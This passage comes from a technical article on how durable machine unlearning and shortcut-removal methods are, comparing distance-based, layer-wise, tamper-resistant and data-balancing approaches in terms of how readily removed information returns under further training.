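This is a large improvement over pruned networks, which averaged about 82% on CIFAR-10 after the same retuning. On Tiny-ImageNet the protection was weaker, with attack success reaching 14.3% for the trigger that differs by image, and accuracy fell by almost five percentage points. A larger ρ generally increased resistance but lowered ordinary accuracy. Min and colleagues used different values of ρ for different triggers on CIFAR-10, but a defender who doesn't know the trigger could only tune ρ by watching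 ordinary accuracy.

The owner of the smile classifier has an easier task, because they know the watermark and have the original biased network to use as W₀, so they don't have to reconstruct either. But these results don't show whether a removal made with path-aware minimisation would last through further training on thousands of biased portraits.

### Distance as a warning sign

Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) also found in *From Dormant to Deleted* that distance matters, in image classifiers that had unlearned individual training pictures. In one experiment, they made a ResNet-18 forget a tenth of CIFAR-10's aeroplane pictures. They chose unusual ones because a classifier can often recognise a typical aeroplane it has never seen, so recognising a typical picture would not show that it remembered it.

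After unlearning, accuracy on the forgotten pictures was about 50%, the same as for a network retrained without them. For many of the unlearning methods, fine-tuning on only the remaining data then raised this accuracy to nearly 100%. The retrained network stayed at 50% under the same fine-tuning, so the unlearned networks still contained some information about the forgotten pictures.

The straight-line distance between the original and unlearned weights, and the linear mode connectivity between them, predicted which methods would resist relearning. Siddiqui and colleagues then designed methods that push the weights away from the original, and these resisted relearning better than methods that work only on outputs or internal representations.

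However, the distance the weights move isn't enough to show that a removal worked. In a plain ReLU network, multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten moves the weights a long way, but the network still computes exactly the same function and the unit detects whatever it detected before. Distance is useful for comparing repairs that change the artifact's influence, but a relearning test is still needed to check that the weights moved in a direction that makes the shortcut harder to relearn.

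A more drastic way to gain distance is to overwrite the weights with noise. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) repeatedly mixes the current weights with new random ones, so they gradually come to resemble those of an untrained network. If each round keeps 90% of the current weights, the old weights make up only 12% of the mixture after 20 rounds. The noise degrades a smile detector as well as a watermark detector, so training on other data has to rebuild whatever the network still needs. Taken far enough, the procedure becomes retraining from scratch, which editing the model was supposed to avoid.

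Strengthening a protection can reduce a model's accuracy even when it adds no noise. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) varied the weight of a regularisation term meant to make language models' unlearning of facts robust. At 0.0001, attacks on the unlearned model easily succeeded. At 0.001, the model was less vulnerable and kept its other knowledge. Accuracy on unseen test questions began to fall at 0.01, and at 1.0 the model also lost accuracy on the facts it was supposed to keep. The useful range was narrow, and finding it required testing both robustness and retained accuracy.

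### Erasing at every layer

One can also try to remove the unwanted information throughout the network, rather than aim to move the weights. Lee, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Erase at the Core*, made a ResNet-50 forget 100 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. They attached small extra networks to its intermediate layers and, at each of them, trained the model to make the representations of forgotten images resemble those of other images while keeping the remaining classes recognisable.

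One paper measured how much information about the forgotten classes remained in a network, on a scale where the original network scores 1 and a network retrained without those classes scores 0. Its method scored 0.05, and the best alternative scored 0.40. The method lowered test accuracy on the other 900 classes from 76.5% to 73.8%, whereas the retrained network reached 77.6%.

Lee and colleagues also treat low similarity to the original network as a sign of success. Their network's similarity was 39 out of 100, and the retrained network's was 86. The retrained network had never seen the forgotten classes, so a network can be free of them and still closely resemble the original. Their network's lower similarity may partly reflect damage to features that the other classes need. Neither measure shows how quickly the forgotten classes would return under further training.

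Adapting this method to the smile classifier would mean making its representations of portraits with bold and faint watermarks similar at every layer, separately for smiling and unsmiling faces. Later layers would then have less of the old watermark signal to reconnect. But training on new biased portraits could still build a new watermark detector from the pixels, so the method would at best achieve parity.

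### Defences that relearning defeated

Some methods try to anticipate further training. Tampering attack resistance (TAR) starts with an unlearned model, simulates an attacker's fine-tuning, and adjusts the weights so that the forgotten material stays unavailable afterwards. When Siddiqui and colleagues applied TAR after three unlearning methods on CIFAR-10, it added no resistance. TAR was designed for language models and may not suit small image classifiers, so a method built to withstand further training won't necessarily do so in a new setting.

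*BLADE* shows how a model can pass demanding output tests and still relearn. Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee (2026), in *BLADE*, train language models to be uncertain about the text they should forget. For each word they minimise

max(0, τ log V − H(p))

where H(p) is the entropy, or uncertainty, of the model's prediction p, V is the number of words and word pieces it can choose from, and τ is a target between 0 and 1. Once uncertainty reaches the target, the loss and its gradient are zero. Between these steps the method repairs damage to other knowledge, with a penalty that increases whenever the damage exceeds a limit.

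Toufikuzzaman and colleagues tested their unlearning method on TOFU, a benchmark about invented authors. The unlearned model gave the forgotten answers a probability between 0.2% and 1.5%, depending on how many authors it had to forget, while a model retrained without those authors gave them 12% to 17%. The method also withstood reworded questions and several other attacks that leave the weights unchanged. However, the researchers report that its performance degrades when an attacker fine-tunes the model on the forgotten data. They think their training moves the model only just far enough to hide the material.

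Two parts of the design fit this explanation. First, the loss stops changing the model once the output is uncertain enough, whereas path-aware minimisation continues past that point. Second, all the changes are in LoRA matrices, so the original weights stay frozen and keep everything they had learned. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues present this as an advantage because switching the LoRA matrices off restores the original model, but it is a weakness when the removal needs to last.

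The frozen weights do protect other knowledge. When Toufikuzzaman and colleagues trained all the weights instead, the model's score on material it should have kept fell from 0.66 to 0.31. LoRA also used between a fifth and a half of the peak memory that other methods needed, although training took roughly one and a half to two times as long as with most of them. This may be a good trade for an owner who is worried only about awkward inputs, but it doesn't help much if a classifier will soon be trained on biased data again.

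### Changing what the data reward

With all the protections described so far, the watermark still helps predict the label. Balancing the data removes that correlation. This is unusually easy for the smile classifier, because software can copy each portrait and replace the bold watermark with the faint one while keeping the label.

Suppose the classifier's output is ŷ = q + ra, where q depends only on the face, a is again +1 or −1 for the watermark, and r is the reliance on it. The average of (y − ŷ)a over the two copies of any portrait is −r, so training pushes any remaining reliance back towards zero. This holds for each pair separately, so it doesn't depend on how well the classifier recognises smiles.

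The exact repair that resisted retuning relied on the same kind of data. Dreyer and colleagues also tested a version that works on activations, called Augmentive ClArC (A-ClArC). During fine-tuning, it shifts every image's activations to the artifact's average position along v, so the network has to classify without that information. It doesn't need realistic pasted artifacts, but it still depends on a good estimate of v. On ResNet-18, A-ClArC did better than P-ClArC in two of the four tasks in the table above and worse in the other two. RR-ClArC did better than A-ClArC in all four.

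Many artifacts, such as gender or a hospital's staining process, can't be swapped by software, so the owner has to find real counterexamples. In 1,000 portraits with the watermark pattern from the smile experiment, 980 follow the pattern and 20 don't, so each exception would need 49 times the usual weight to balance the data. A large network can memorise 20 images, so low loss on them doesn't guarantee good accuracy on new ones. Delzer and Bender warn of such memorisation with Group DRO, which gives more weight to whichever combination of class and artifact currently has the highest loss.

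Discarding images is no easier. Retraining the last layer on a balanced set requires cutting every group to the size of the smallest. With eight training portraits in each rare group, a balanced smile set would contain just 32. More classes or several artifacts would divide the data further. Someone also has to label the artifact in each image. Delzer and Bender tested an automatic alternative that groups images by the regions that influenced the network's decision, but it worked poorly with complex features and very small groups.

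Counterfactual knowledge distillation can create the missing examples. A generative model alters each training image just enough to change the classifier's decision, and a human expert, or a second model known to be unbiased, checks whether the correct label has changed too. If the edit only darkened the watermark, the person still isn't smiling, so the altered portrait is added to the training set with its original label. The method needs no artifact labels and can work even if every training image follows the shortcut. It was the most consistently effective correction in Delzer and Bender's comparison. However, it requires a good image generator and an expert judgement on every altered image, and problems with many classes require many more alterations.

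None of this is permanent if balanced data are used only once. If the owner mixes 2,000 stored, balanced portraits into an update with 1,000 new biased ones, the correlation between watermark and label falls from 0.96 to 0.32. The watermark is then less useful for predicting the label, but it still helps. Adding a copy of each new portrait with the watermark swapped would bring the correlation to zero, but it would double the number of new portraits.
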